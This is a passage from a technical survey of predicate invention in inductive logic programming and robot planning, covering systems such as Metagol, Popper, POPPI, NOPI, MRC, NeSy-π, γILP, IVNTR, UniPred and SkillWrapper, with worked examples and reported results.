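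Filling in templates this way can also produce predicates that stand for a whole procedure. Cropper and colleagues extended Metagol so that an invented predicate can be an argument of another predicate. One task is to decrypt messages in which each letter has moved one place forward in the alphabet, so that "mphjd" stands for "logic". Without the extension, the program has 12 literals, most of which only step through the two strings. The extended system produces a 6-literal program that uses `map`, which applies an operation to every item of a list, and invents the operation "replace a letter with the one before it".

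Metagol can also save the predicates it invents for use in later tasks. In an experiment by Dianhuan Lin and co-workers that Cropper and Dumančić describe, Metagol worked on 17 string-editing tasks. It first solved those that needed only one rule and added the solutions to its background knowledge. It then tried longer programs, adding their solutions and any invented predicates too. This way it solved three tasks that it could not solve when it learned each task separately. But as the background knowledge grows, irrelevant parts of it slow learning, so a later system called Forgetgol deletes some of what it has learned.

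The main difficulty with metarules is choosing them, because too many make the search unmanageable and too few may exclude every correct program. A user who does not know roughly what the answer looks like has little basis for choosing. Metagol is also unsuitable for predicates with more than two arguments, and it cannot handle mislabelled examples, so it cannot be used on most records of human judgements.

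Cropper and Dumančić built Brute to learn longer programs than Metagol can. Brute first invents predicates, before using the task's examples, by combining the given predicates into every small program within set limits. It then chains these programs together, using a score that measures how far the current output is from the correct one. Suppose it has to turn 1 into 4 and 7 into 10, and the score is the sum of the two differences. The score starts at 6. Applying an invented "add two" reduces it to 2, and applying "add one" reduces it to 0.

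In one test, Metagol and Brute had 60 seconds per task to learn, from a single example, how a robot could bring about a given arrangement of itself and a ball on a grid. Metagol solved 8% of the tasks on a 6-by-6 grid, while Brute still solved 67% on a 10-by-10 grid. Brute's largest program had 18 rules and 69 literals, compared with 5 rules and 15 literals for Metagol's. But Brute needs a suitable score for each domain, and the score can steer its search in the wrong direction. When the goal was to move the ball to a certain cell, Brute sometimes first sent the robot there without the ball, because this reduced the measured distance.

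### Learning from failures

Popper, which Cropper and Morel introduced in 2021, needs no templates. It repeats three stages:

- *Generate.* A logic solver produces a program that satisfies all current constraints.
- *Test.* Popper runs the program on the examples.
- *Constrain.* If the program fails, Popper works out which other programs must fail for the same reason and adds constraints that exclude them.

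In the lego example, the rule "lego builders are happy" wrongly implies that Bob is happy. Any more general program would make the same mistake, so Popper excludes them all. When a program misses a positive example, Popper excludes all more specific programs, which would miss it too. These constraints never remove a correct solution. Popper increases the permitted number of literals only after ruling out all shorter programs, so the first solution it finds has as few literals as possible.

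Cropper and Morel then added predicate invention and called the result POPPI. The user sets the maximum number of rules, literals and variables, but does not have to supply metarules or describe the new predicates. If a program may have up to n rules, POPPI makes n − 1 new predicate symbols available. The solver chooses how many arguments each symbol has, and POPPI infers the arguments' types from how the program uses them. For example, if `inv1` passes its first argument to `tail`, that argument must be a list.

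Further constraints remove pointless programs. An invented symbol must have a definition, and some rule must use it. `inv2` may appear only if `inv1` does, so the solver does not consider copies of a program that differ only in numbering. POPPI also needed a new constraint for programs that entail none of the positive examples. Popper discarded any larger program that contained one of these. That is not safe with invention, because rules that achieve nothing alone may become useful once other rules call them. POPPI discards the larger program only if no other rule connects with the failed part. In that case the part contributes nothing, and deleting it would give a shorter program.

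Cropper and Morel first tested POPPI on tasks they designed to benefit from invention. A robot on a 100-by-100 grid had to move right exactly k times, and the background knowledge contained only `right`, which moves it one cell. For each k from 4 to 24 in steps of 4, the learner had ten positive examples, k − 1 negative examples with fewer moves, and a two-minute time limit. POPPI can express 16 moves with ten literals by defining `inv1` as four moves in a row and using `inv1` four times.

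POPPI did far better than Popper, which needs a single rule with 17 literals. For eight or more moves, however, Popper could not succeed. The settings allowed at most five literals in a rule's body, so no correct program without invention existed, and Cropper and Morel recorded the full two minutes for Popper. They add that a limit of 24 did not produce solutions in time either. Metagol was the fastest when it had no recursive metarule, because each new predicate can double the previous one's moves. It reached 16 moves with four rules and three invented predicates. With a recursive metarule added, it did badly, while POPPI continued to do well. A second test, finding the kth item of a list from one positive example, gave much the same results.

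The third test measured how much allowing invention harms accuracy and speed when it is not needed. It used ten programming puzzles, such as finding the last item of a list or a duplicate in it. Each had 10 positive and 10 negative examples for training and 2,000 for testing. POPPI and Popper had the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point on nine puzzles, and on the duplicate puzzle they scored 98% and 99%. POPPI was usually slower. On the duplicate puzzle, it took 91 seconds and Popper took 48. Cropper and Morel write that the difference was always less than double, but their table shows that POPPI took 0.7 seconds on list membership and Popper 0.2. The slowdown was still modest, but these runs allowed at most two rules and therefore only one invented predicate.

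POPPI still repeats a lot of work. When it has to move the robot eight cells, it may test a program that makes one double step and two single ones. After this fails, POPPI will test the program that makes a single step, a double step and another single step, although both programs move the robot four cells. Unfolding the programs and comparing them would show that they are the same.

### Invention with negation

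For some rules, an invented predicate does more than save space. Cerna and Cropper take their example from Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about arrangements of coloured pieces. Suppose the rule is "all the cones are red". In the rules that most ILP systems learn, a variable that occurs only in the body means "there is some". Such a rule can state that there is a red cone, or that there are two, but not that every cone is red. Cerna and Cropper's system, NOPI, extends Popper and learns this instead:

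```
f(S) :- scene(S), not inv1(S).
inv1(S) :- cone(S,P), not red(P).
```

The invented predicate means "there is a cone that is not red", and the first rule negates it. Here, `not` means that the system cannot derive the statement, which is the closed-world assumption again.

The same device expresses exceptions, which are common in norms. For leap years, NOPI learned:

```
leapyear(Year) :- divisible4(Year), not inv1(Year).
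inv1(Year) :- divisible100(Year), not inv2(Year).
inv2(Year) :- divisible400(Year).
```

Here `inv1` is the exception for years such as 1900, and `inv2` is an exception to that exception, for years such as 2000. Aleph, an older system that can use negation but cannot invent predicates, mostly listed leap years one by one.

Negation makes it harder to learn from failures. If `f` uses the negation of `inv1`, adding a rule for `inv1` makes `inv1` true in more cases and `f` true in fewer. Popper's constraints are valid only if extra rules never remove conclusions, so with negation they could exclude correct programs. NOPI counts the negations between each invented predicate and the target, and if the number is odd, it reverses the constraints for that predicate's rules. It excludes programs where the number is odd by one route and even by another. Cerna and Cropper prove that this does not reduce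 expressive power, because the learner can define the predicate twice under different names. On the task "exactly one cone is blue", NOPI was 100% accurate with the corrected constraints and 55% accurate with the old ones.

Cerna and Cropper compared the systems on 23 tasks that should benefit from combining negation with invention, with a limit of 300 seconds each. Every system could negate the given predicates, but Popper could not negate invented ones. NOPI scored 100% on 22 tasks and 92% on the other. Popper scored 0% on 16 tasks and at most 82% on the other seven. One of the hardest tasks for NOPI was "the largest cone is red", which took two invented predicates and two layers of negation.

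NOPI did much worse than Popper on 37 other tasks, which need neither negation nor invention. NOPI scored 0% on 23 of them, and Popper scored 0% on 5. On 19 tasks NOPI ran out of time and scored nothing, while Popper scored at least 95%, sometimes within a few seconds. POPPI's modest loss of performance on the programming puzzles does not carry over to richer languages. Cerna and Cropper attribute the failures to the much larger number of programs NOPI has to search, and they say the main direction for future work is to detect automatically which tasks need these features. For now, the user has to decide whether to turn them on.

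### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent work often pairs invention with another method that supplies something the rule learner lacks. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) combines PyGol, an ILP system that invents predicates, with Z3, a solver for arithmetic constraints. In one of its tasks, a member of a network is active if a path of two links leads from it to a member whose influence score is above some threshold. PyGol invents `reach2` for the two-link path, and Z3 finds the threshold. Without invention, the learner failed on everything except the simplest task. When it could invent predicates but lacked Z3, it found the right structure but was inaccurate because it could not adjust the threshold. The combination would suit norms with numerical limits, such as the one about cleaning a river that is more than 30% dirty.

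The work says the two-link pattern cannot be represented without an auxiliary predicate, but it also writes the pattern as one rule that uses only `edge` and `score`. The learner must therefore need `reach2` because of restrictions on the rules it may form, like the limit of five body literals in POPPI's robot test.

Such restrictions also affect which predicate a system invents. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) illustrates invention with the task of defining even numbers from zero and the successor relation. In its example, the invented predicate `succ2` relates each number to the number two higher, so a number is even if it can be reached from zero in steps of two. For the same task, Cropper and Dumančić show a Metagol program whose invented predicate is true of odd numbers. Both programs define "even" correctly, though `succ2` is a relation between two numbers and "odd" is a property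 of one, so we cannot tell from a rule's correctness which concepts a learner used to reach it.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) finds that traditional methods often produce predicates with no clear meaning, and predicts that language models will help by proposing definitions together with names. In *ADVENT* (2026), a language model does this and a logic program checks each proposal. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds that a formal check can show that a predicate is consistent with the stated premises, but not that it corresponds to a regularity in nature.

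All the symbolic methods in this section define new predicates using only the vocabulary they start with. Cropper and Morel open their paper with two historical examples of invented predicates, Galileo's concept of acceleration and Joule's concept of thermal energy. A learner with predicates for distance and time, and enough arithmetic, could in principle define acceleration, but it could not define the temperature of water, which Joule measured with a thermometer. Someone would have to add the thermometer readings to the learner's background knowledge before any of these systems could use them.

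## Finding new predicates by clustering, compression and neural perception

Most of the ILP systems described so far invent a predicate because it helps them define a particular target, such as `grandparent`. Other methods look for regularities in the facts before anyone has chosen a target. *Turning 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton, 2020) describes their purpose as better knowledge representation. Predicates found this way can serve many later tasks, but they may not be relevant to a given one.

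### Clusters of objects and relations

The simplest such method is to sort objects into groups and treat "belongs to group 3" as a new predicate. *Statistical Predicate Invention* (Kok and Domingos, 2007) extended this to relations. Its algorithm clusters two objects together if they stand in similar relations to similar objects, and two relations together if they connect similar objects.

They argued that one set of clusters is not enough, because a person's colleagues best predict her technical skills and her friends best predict her hobbies. A single grouping would mix colleagues with friends and predict both skills and hobbies badly. The algorithm, MRC ("multiple relational clusterings"), therefore lets each person belong to a work cluster and a friendship cluster at once.

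Within one clustering, every object and every relation belongs to exactly one cluster. A statement such as `treats(penicillin, pneumonia)` then falls into one combination of clusters, made up of the relation's cluster and the clusters of its two arguments. MRC assumes that all statements in combination k have the same probability pₖ of being true. It looks for the clusters Γ with the highest score:

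score(Γ) = Σₖ [ tₖ log pₖ + fₖ log(1 − pₖ) ] − λ · (number of clusters)

Here tₖ and fₖ are the numbers of true and false statements in combination k. The first part of the score increases as the clusters predict the facts better, and the second part subtracts a penalty of λ for each cluster. MRC estimates pₖ as (tₖ + β) / (tₖ + fₖ + 2β), where β keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there are few statements. Kok and Domingos set both λ and β to 1.

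Suppose a hospital log records which of six people enter which of four rooms. Three nurses enter every room and three visitors enter none, so 12 of the 24 possible statements are true. Leaving out the constant charge for the rooms and the relation, the scores are:

| Clusters of people | Fit to the facts | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all six together | −16.6 | 1 | −17.6 |
| nurses, visitors | −1.8 | 2 | −3.8 |
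| each person alone | −4.4 | 6 | −10.4 |

MRC would choose the middle row. A reader would call the first cluster "nurse", although the log doesn't record anyone's job. A visitor who entered all four rooms would also be in that cluster.

MRC starts with one cluster of each type. It moves objects and relations between clusters, and splits and merges clusters, as long as the score rises. It then repeats the search inside each combination of clusters, which lets it group an object with different objects for different relations.

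Kok and Domingos hid a tenth of the statements in each of four datasets and had MRC predict them. On medical concepts and on the kinship terms of an Aboriginal community, MRC did much better than an earlier method that used a single clustering. The two methods did about equally well on animals and on nations. Some of MRC's clusters are easy to interpret. In examples published alongside the paper, one cluster contains diagnostic and laboratory procedures, which diagnose diseases but do not prevent or treat them. Another contains medical and drug-delivery devices, which prevent and treat diseases but do not diagnose them.

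The readable part of an MRC predicate is a list of its members, together with the probability that each kind of statement about them is true. No part of the predicate is a classifier trained on raw observations. But there can be many lists to read. MRC produced an average of 1,044 clusters for the kinship data, which has 104 people and 26 terms. A list of members also gives no rule for deciding whether a new object belongs. The hidden statements were all about objects that MRC had already seen, and Kok and Domingos left tests on new objects for later.

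### Compressing the facts

Dumančić, Meert and Blockeel (2016), in *Theory reconstruction*, blamed the slow progress of predicate invention on the lack of a general definition of the problem. They proposed borrowing a definition from autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. A set of invented predicates would be good if a program could use it to reconstruct the patterns in the original data, such as "some smoker has cancer".

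Dumančić, Guns and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Relational Representations with Auto-encoding Logic Programs*, built a version that restores the facts themselves. It learns two logic programs. The encoder E defines invented predicates from the original ones, and the decoder D defines the original predicates from the invented ones. Suppose the data consists of five facts: Ann is the mother of Carl and Dora, Bob is their father, and Ann is female. One possible encoder is:

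```
inv1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
inv1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
inv2(X) :- female(X).
```

A matching decoder is:

```
mother(X,Y) :- inv1(X,Y), inv2(X).
father(X,Y) :- inv1(X,Y).
female(X) :- inv2(X).
```

The learner minimises the number of facts on which the original data KB and the restored data disagree:

loss = | D(E(KB)) Δ KB |

The symbol Δ stands for the facts that are in exactly one of the two sets. In the example, the decoder restores all five facts but adds two false ones, that Ann is the father of Carl and of Dora, so the loss is 2.

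Copying every predicate under a new name would bring the loss to zero and achieve nothing. To prevent this, the learner limits the average number of facts per invented predicate:

(w₁ + … + wₙ) / n ≤ γG

Here wᵢ is the number of facts for the i-th invented predicate, G is the average for the original predicates, and the user chooses γ. The tests used compression levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In the example, G is 5/3. Copies would have the same average, so any γ below 1 rules them out. It also rules out the program above, because `inv1`, which means "parent", has four facts and `inv2` has one, for an average of 2.5. The limit therefore disfavors broad concepts, and a program that contains "parent" also needs predicates that are true of very few cases to lower the average.

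The learner lists possible encoder and decoder rules of two or three literals. It discards any decoder rule that produces more false facts than true ones. A constraint solver then searches for the best combination of the remaining rules. Most runs took less than an hour.

Dumančić and colleagues gave the same probabilistic rule learner either the original or the invented predicates, and scored it from 0 to 1 on how well it found true facts without false alarms. Invention raised the score from 0.18 to 0.68 on a task about duplicate publication records, and by 0.09 to 0.18 on three other datasets. They attribute the large gain to their limit of three literals per rule. With the original predicates, the learner could not express that two records are duplicates if they have similar titles, the same authors and the same venue. As in the family-tree example, a higher limit might have made invention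 less important.

An auto-encoding logic program consists entirely of readable definitions that can be unfolded into the original vocabulary. For norms, the weak point is the loss, which counts every fact equally. If a log has 10,000 routine entries and five injuries, restoring none of the injuries adds only five to the loss. The learner requires at least one decoder rule for each original predicate, but that rule need not restore all the predicate's facts.

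### Predicates built on an object detector

Both of these methods start from facts that someone has already written down. NeSy-π, which Sha, Shindo and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, describe, starts from images of objects on a table, some showing a pattern (positive scenes) and some not (negative scenes). It works with αILP, an existing rule learner for images, in these steps:

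1. A neural network finds the objects in each image and labels their shape and colour. Sha and colleagues trained it beforehand on scenes in which the objects already had labels. A depth camera gives each object's position.
2. The system turns these results into a few basic predicates: an object's presence, shape and colour, the distance and direction between two objects, and the slope of a row of objects. Distances and directions come in ranges, such as twentieths of the table's width.
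3. Starting from "there is an object in the scene", αILP adds one condition at a time to produce candidate clauses.
4. NeSy-π scores each clause and keeps the best.
5. It joins several clauses into a new predicate, which is true whenever at least one of them is. It scores these predicates in the same way, adds the best to the vocabulary, and returns to step 3.

A clause C is necessary for the pattern if it is true in every positive scene, and sufficient if it is false in every negative one. The scores measure how close it comes to each. Let r(d) be the system's confidence, from 0 to 1, that C is true in scene d:

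necessity = average of r(d) over the positive scenes

sufficiency = average of 1 − r(d) over the negative scenes

The overall score is the product of necessity and sufficiency. Joining clauses can raise necessity and lower sufficiency, because the new predicate is true in more scenes, both positive and negative. The number of possible groups also grows fast with the number of clauses. Ten clauses give 1,013 groups of two or more.

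Sha and colleagues made three datasets with a game engine, using spheres, cubes and cylinders in three colours. In the first, up to four objects form a simple pattern. In the second, five or more form a shape, and in the third, they form a letter of the alphabet. The table gives the overall scores, which are not the same as accuracy:

| Pattern | αILP alone | With NeSy-π |
|---|---|---|
| two objects close together | 0.43 | 0.91 |
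| two objects on a diagonal | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| three objects alike | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| two matching pairs | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| check mark | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| parallel rows | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| perpendicular rows | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| square | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| letters (average of 26) | 0.86 | 0.91 |

αILP normally comes with handwritten definitions of concepts such as "same colour", and Sha and colleagues left these out. The comparison therefore shows that invented predicates are much better than none, but not that they are as good as a designer's. On letters, where αILP did well without help, the main gain was in speed, with an average training time of 65 minutes instead of 126.

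When the team tested the letter rules on near misses (letters with one object removed), sufficiency fell from 0.98 to 0.77. They call the system robust because αILP alone scored about 0.70, but a norm that wrongly applied to nearly a quarter of near misses would be a poor one.

In NeSy-π, the definition of each invented predicate is readable, while shape, colour and position come from the trained detector and the depth camera. Reading the definitions can reveal mistakes. For "two matching pairs", one invented predicate lists the allowed colours as green with pink, green with blue, and blue with pink. It is false if both pairs are green, although that scene fits the pattern's description. For "close together", Sha and colleagues interpret the invented predicate as a distance between 15% and 40% of the table's width, so two objects that nearly touch would not count as close.

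### When the detector misses a property

All objects in these scenes have the same size and surface, and the detector has no labels for either. If the real pattern were "one of the objects is cracked", NeSy-π could not express it, like the hospital robot without *curtain closed*, because its invented predicates only combine the outputs of the detector and the depth camera. Sha and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the system builds its predicates. The remedy is to label cracks in a set of images and retrain the detector.

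EXPIL, a successor from the same group, does not use a detector at all. Sha, Shindo and colleagues (2024), in *EXPIL*, applied the method to simple video games and took the objects' positions directly from the game. The positive examples for an action are the states in which a trained neural network took that action, and the negative examples are the states in which it did something else. The designer supplies only distance, direction and a test for whether an object is absent. EXPIL first cuts distance and direction into narrow ranges. It then joins many ranges into one broad predicate and removes them one by one until the predicate is sufficient enough. In Getout, where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy, one result was:

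```
inv1(X) :- distance_0.04_to_0.05(enemy,player,X).
inv1(X) :- distance_0.05_to_0.06(enemy,player,X).
inv1(X) :- distance_0.06_to_0.07(enemy,player,X).
inv1(X) :- distance_0.07_to_0.08(enemy,player,X).
```

Sha and colleagues read this as a safe distance for jumping over the enemy. EXPIL averaged 13.7 points in Getout, against 13.5 for human players, 3.8 for a neural agent and −26.1 for a rule-based agent without invention. In the other two games it beat the rule-based agent but not the humans, and in one of them the neural agent scored slightly higher than EXPIL (4.5 against 4.3).

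EXPIL's predicates and rules are readable, but when several rules apply, learned numerical weights determine the action. The predicates also describe what the neural network did, so if the network regularly acted badly, EXPIL would search for a predicate that captured that behavior.

### Clustering images without labels

A more recent system combines clustering with images and needs no labels for the objects. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, call it γILP. A pretrained neural network turns each object's image into a list of numbers, and γILP sorts these lists into clusters while it learns rules about which clusters occur in positive images. Training minimises the sum

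(error of the rules' verdicts) + λ · (distance of objects from their cluster's centre)

The rules contain placeholders such as `p1(V,R)`, where V and R each stand for a cluster. Language models then describe what sample images from the clusters have in common or how they are related.

Gao and colleagues tested γILP on drawings of coloured shapes, with 30 images for training and 30 for testing. In the best of ten runs, it was 100% accurate on "there is a red object" and "there is a triangle". A harder pattern had two pairs of objects with matching shapes, one pair with the same colour and the other with different colours. On this pattern γILP reached 75%, and GPT-5, the best of the vision and language models they compared, reached 67%. The final rule was "two objects have the same shape and different colours", which describes only the second pair and so accepts some images that don't fit the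 pattern. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) warns that invented predicates can differ in this way from the concept a person has in mind.

Less of an invented predicate is readable in γILP than in NeSy-π. Whether a placeholder is true depends on the neural network and the clusters, and its description comes afterwards. The description can also change the rule. For the two-pair pattern, γILP learned one predicate about triangles and another about circles, but the system merged their descriptions into a rule about any shape, including squares. Anyone checking the final sentence is therefore checking a broader rule than the one γILP learned from the images.

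Because γILP doesn't use fixed labels, it could in principle group cracked objects together without a label for them, but only if the pretrained network represents cracked and intact objects differently. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) instead breaks a complex concept into rules over simpler predicates, has a vision-language model judge each predicate, and calculates the confidence in the concept from the confidence in those judgements. Someone who doubts the result can then find which judgement was wrong, provided the predicates include the property that matters.

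## Inventing predicates that make robot planning work

Systems such as NeSy-π and γILP invent predicates to tell positive images from negative ones. A robot that plans ahead needs predicates to work out, before it acts, whether a sequence of skills such as "open the cupboard" and "pick up the bottle" will succeed. Its camera images and joint angles contain far more detail than it needs for this, so robotics researchers tend to judge a new predicate by whether it helps the robot predict if a plan will work.

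### Which symbols a set of skills requires

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) asked which symbols a robot needs once it has its skills. They treat a symbol as a name for a set of states and a test for whether the current state is in that set. Each skill o has an initiation set I(o), the set of states in which the robot can run it. The image Im(X, o) is the set of states the robot might end up in after running o from a state in X.

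Suppose the robot starts somewhere in the set Z and wants to run o₁ and then o₂. It can be certain of running both if and only if

Z ⊆ I(o₁) and Im(Z, o₁) ⊆ I(o₂)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". A longer plan needs one more comparison for each extra skill, and the goal counts as a last skill that the robot can run only in goal states. Konidaris and colleagues prove that a robot that can represent every initiation set and compute every image can decide whether any plan is certain to work. These symbols are also necessary, because any other correct test would have to express the same comparisons. The three researchers had first published this result in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*.

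Images can be arbitrarily hard to compute, but they are easy to compute for a skill that ends in the same set of states wherever it starts. If all skills are like this, the robot only has to check, for each pair, whether the end states of one lie inside the initiation set of the other. Planning then means finding a path through a graph. Many skills change only part of the world. For example, opening a cupboard doesn't change the cooler. For these skills, the method records which variables each one changes and creates separate symbols for different parts of the world.

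The proofs use two standards for models. A *sound* model describes exactly the states the robot could be in after a plan. A *suitable* model may get those states wrong, but it always correctly predicts which skills the robot can run next. In a simulated playroom, for example, a hand moving to a button stops to the left or right of it, depending on where the hand came from. The robot can press the button from either side, so a suitable model can ignore which side the hand is on.

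The playroom has 33 numerical features and 20 skills. With initiation sets and end states written by hand, the method produced 20 symbols, and a standard planner used them to find a 13-step plan in under three milliseconds. Learned classifiers were not exact enough to replace the handwritten definitions. For example, moving the hand to the button leaves it within 0.05 units, and pressing works only within that distance. If the learned range for where the hand ends up is slightly too wide, it no longer fits inside the range where pressing works, and the planner rejects a plan that works.

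Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. A precondition becomes a classifier that gives the probability that a skill can run, and the end states become a probability distribution. A plan's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so a plan with two steps of 0.95 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.855. In a computer game, an agent learned its symbols from 4,000 skill executions and then planned a solution of 42 skills in under a fifth of a second.

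A real two-armed robot used the same method to learn from 167 skill executions how to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. Its symbols had names such as `symbol1`, which the researchers identified as "in front of the cupboard" by drawing pictures of typical states. Because of an error in compressing the depth images, one learned rule gave a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip a light switch.

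### Scoring predicates by planning time

Konidaris and colleagues derive the symbols from the skills. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, instead generate many candidate predicates and keep the ones that make planning fast. In bilevel planning, the upper level uses predicates to find a sequence of skills that should reach the goal. The lower level chooses numerical details, such as where to grip a block, and simulates the result. If it cannot make the sequence work, the upper level finds another.

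The upper level needs an *operator* for each skill. An operator lists the skill's preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The program learns operators from demonstrations by grouping the steps that used the same skill and changed the same facts. An operator's preconditions are the facts that were true before every step in its group.

The inputs are 50 to 200 demonstrations, the skills, a simulator, the recorded features of each object, and the predicates needed to state goals. Invention then has three parts:

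- *Grammar.* The program starts from the goal predicates and from comparisons such as "the block's height is at most 0.5". It adds negation and "for all", and lists 200 candidates, simplest first.
- *Score.* It estimates how long planning would take with a given set of predicates.
- *Search.* It begins with the goal predicates alone, repeatedly adds the candidate that improves the score most, and stops when no candidate helps.

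Measuring the real planning time would mean training neural networks for every set of predicates. The score avoids this by running only the upper level and comparing each plan π with the demonstration π* for the same task:

estimated probability that π works = (1 − ε) · ε^|length(π) − length(π*)|, with ε = 0.00001

The reasoning is that the demonstrations are close to optimal, so a shorter plan has probably left out a necessary step. The score combines these probabilities with the amount of searching and a fixed penalty for trying to carry out a plan. If no plan considered is likely to work, the score is close to the maximum penalty of 100,000.

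Silver and colleagues illustrate this with blocks. The goal is a tower with b1 on b2 and b2 on b3, but a fourth block, b4, is sitting on b2. If nothing is on b1 or b3, the shortest solution has six steps: pick up b4, put it on the table, pick up b2, stack it, pick up b1 and stack it. The formula then gives these values for the first plan the planner finds:

| Predicates | First plan | Steps | Estimated probability |
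|---|---|---|---|
| `On`, `OnTable` | stack b2, stack b1 | 2 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| with `Holding` added | pick up b2, stack it, pick up b1, stack it | 4 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| with `NothingAbove` added | pick up b4, pick up b2, stack it, pick up b1, stack it | 5 | 10⁻⁵ |
| with `HandEmpty` added | the six-step solution | 6 | 0.99999 |

The first plan stacks blocks that the robot has not picked up. Once `Holding` is in the vocabulary, the program finds that the robot was holding the block before every demonstrated stacking step. `Holding` becomes a precondition of stacking, so the planner can no longer propose stacking a block the robot isn't holding. The second plan still fails because b4 is in the way, and the third because the robot would have to hold two blocks at once.

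The researchers tested the method on 50 new tasks in each of four simulated environments, with ten seconds to plan. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over ten runs:

| Environment | Invented for planning | Designed by hand | Invented for accurate prediction | Goal predicates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| placing blocks on targets | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 39.6 |
| building towers | 98.4 | 98.6 | 19.0 | 3.2 |
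| painting objects | 100.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| using tools | 96.8 | 100.0 | 26.2 | 0.0 |

The predicates in the fourth column come from a common earlier objective, which requires only that the operators predict the demonstrated steps correctly. In the tower task, adding `Holding` is enough, so the search stops there. The demonstrations never show the robot failing to pick up a covered block, so a model can predict every step without representing that covered blocks can't be picked up.

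Planning-based invention is slow. Learning took about five hours for the tools environment, compared with three minutes with hand-designed predicates. The demonstrations also came from a planner that used the hand-designed predicates, so someone had already worked out a good vocabulary for each environment.

### Training classifiers on images

A grammar over recorded features is of little use to a robot that has only a camera. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) introduced IVNTR, a method that trains a neural network for each predicate instead. The predicates have names such as `P1_1`, so a reader has to infer their meaning from the operators. In one transport task, the Pick skill requires `P1_1` and the Grasp skill makes it false, so the robot must do all its picking before it grasps. The operators show how `P1_1` affects a plan, but not what physical state it represents.

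These networks train on unlabeled images, using a signal that comes from an *effect vector*. This vector is a guess about how each skill changes the predicate: +1 if the skill makes it true, −1 if the skill makes it false, and 0 if the skill doesn't change it. Suppose the skills are Pick, Place and Push, and the guess is (−1, +1, 0). When the robot picks up a toy and then places it, the predicate must be true at first, false while the robot holds the toy, and true again afterwards. A network can learn this, and a person would call the result "hand empty". The guess (−1, −1, 0) requires the predicate to be false just after picking and true just before placing. Those are the same state, so no network can satisfy both requirements and the training error stays high.

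With ten skills there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible vectors, and IVNTR has to search them without outside guidance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, use a language model to suggest vectors. Their system, UniPred, works as follows:

1. The language model receives the skills, the goal predicates, predicates for fixed properties such as colour, and a few demonstrations. It proposes new predicates and their effects.
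2. UniPred trains a network for each proposal. The loss penalises facts that change when they should stay the same, and facts that do not change as predicted.
3. It tests the network on held-out data, converts the error into a score from 0 to 100, and returns this to the language model, which revises its proposals.
4. From the predicates with low error, it selects a set using a planning score like that of Silver and colleagues.

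In the last step, UniPred also builds defined predicates from the perceptual ones. Its main example is a robot that must put all the toys in a box before it wipes the table. Wiping requires "no toy is on the table", but putting a toy away makes this true only if it was the last one. Earlier selection methods needed each predicate to change the same way every time a skill ran, so they could not use this predicate. UniPred's planner predicts only where each toy is and then calculates whether the table is clear, much as *VisualPredicator* does with its derived predicates.

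Wang and colleagues tested UniPred in five simulated environments and two with a real robot arm. It succeeded two to four times as often as methods that depend on prompting a pretrained model, and learned three to four times as fast as methods that learn from the data alone. About 20 demonstrations were enough for the table-cleaning task.

As with other perceptual predicates, the meaning of a UniPred predicate depends on the trained network, and training constrains that meaning only loosely. If the gripper opens and closes only when the robot places or picks up an object, "hand empty" and "gripper open" have the same effect vector, and the network may have learned either.

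### Inventing a predicate when a skill fails

IVNTR and UniPred learn from demonstrations, in which the skills normally work. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) has the robot try its skills and learn from the failures too. It starts with no predicates, operators or tasks. Its inputs are the skills, the types of objects they apply to, camera images from before and after each attempt, and whether the attempt succeeded.

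GPT-5 proposes sequences of skills to try. The program prefers sequences that should produce both successes and failures, and that put skills in orders it has rarely tried. It asks for a new predicate only in two situations:

- A skill succeeded in one attempt and failed in another, but the current model predicts success in both.
- A successful attempt and a failed one changed the same predicates, so the model has no record of what the success achieved.

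Both are versions of the clash in which identical cases get opposite verdicts, but here the verdict is the outcome of a skill rather than a person's judgement. GPT-5 compares the two attempts and proposes a predicate that distinguishes them. It also uses the predicate's description to label the predicate true or false in each image.

A predicate invented to explain two attempts could easily be useless for the rest, so the program learns trial operators with the new predicate and checks them against every attempt so far. Each successful attempt should satisfy the preconditions of at least one operator, and no failed attempt should satisfy any. The program keeps the predicate if it scores high enough on this test and a similar one for effects.

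Yang and colleagues prove that once the program has resolved every such clash, the model's predictions of success and failure match all recorded attempts. They also prove that the average error on new attempts approaches zero as the robot collects more data. The second proof assumes that GPT-5 judges every image correctly, but in practice it makes mistakes.

The main test used a simulated kitchen with five skills and six objects. Of the 50 problems, 20 were easy (at most 7 steps), 20 were hard (at most 15 steps) and 10 were impossible, where the right response was to return no plan. The table shows the average percentage of correct responses over five runs:

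| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| operators written by an expert | 81 | 58 | 100 |
| the simulator's own predicates | 79 | 22 | 42 |
| SkillWrapper | 74 | 40 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper without the preferences for sequences | 76 | 24 | 80 |
| GPT-5 invents predicates from all images at once | 23 | 2 | 63 |
| a model chooses each action directly | 46 | 14 | 20 |
| SkillWrapper with random skills | 4 | 0 | 100 |

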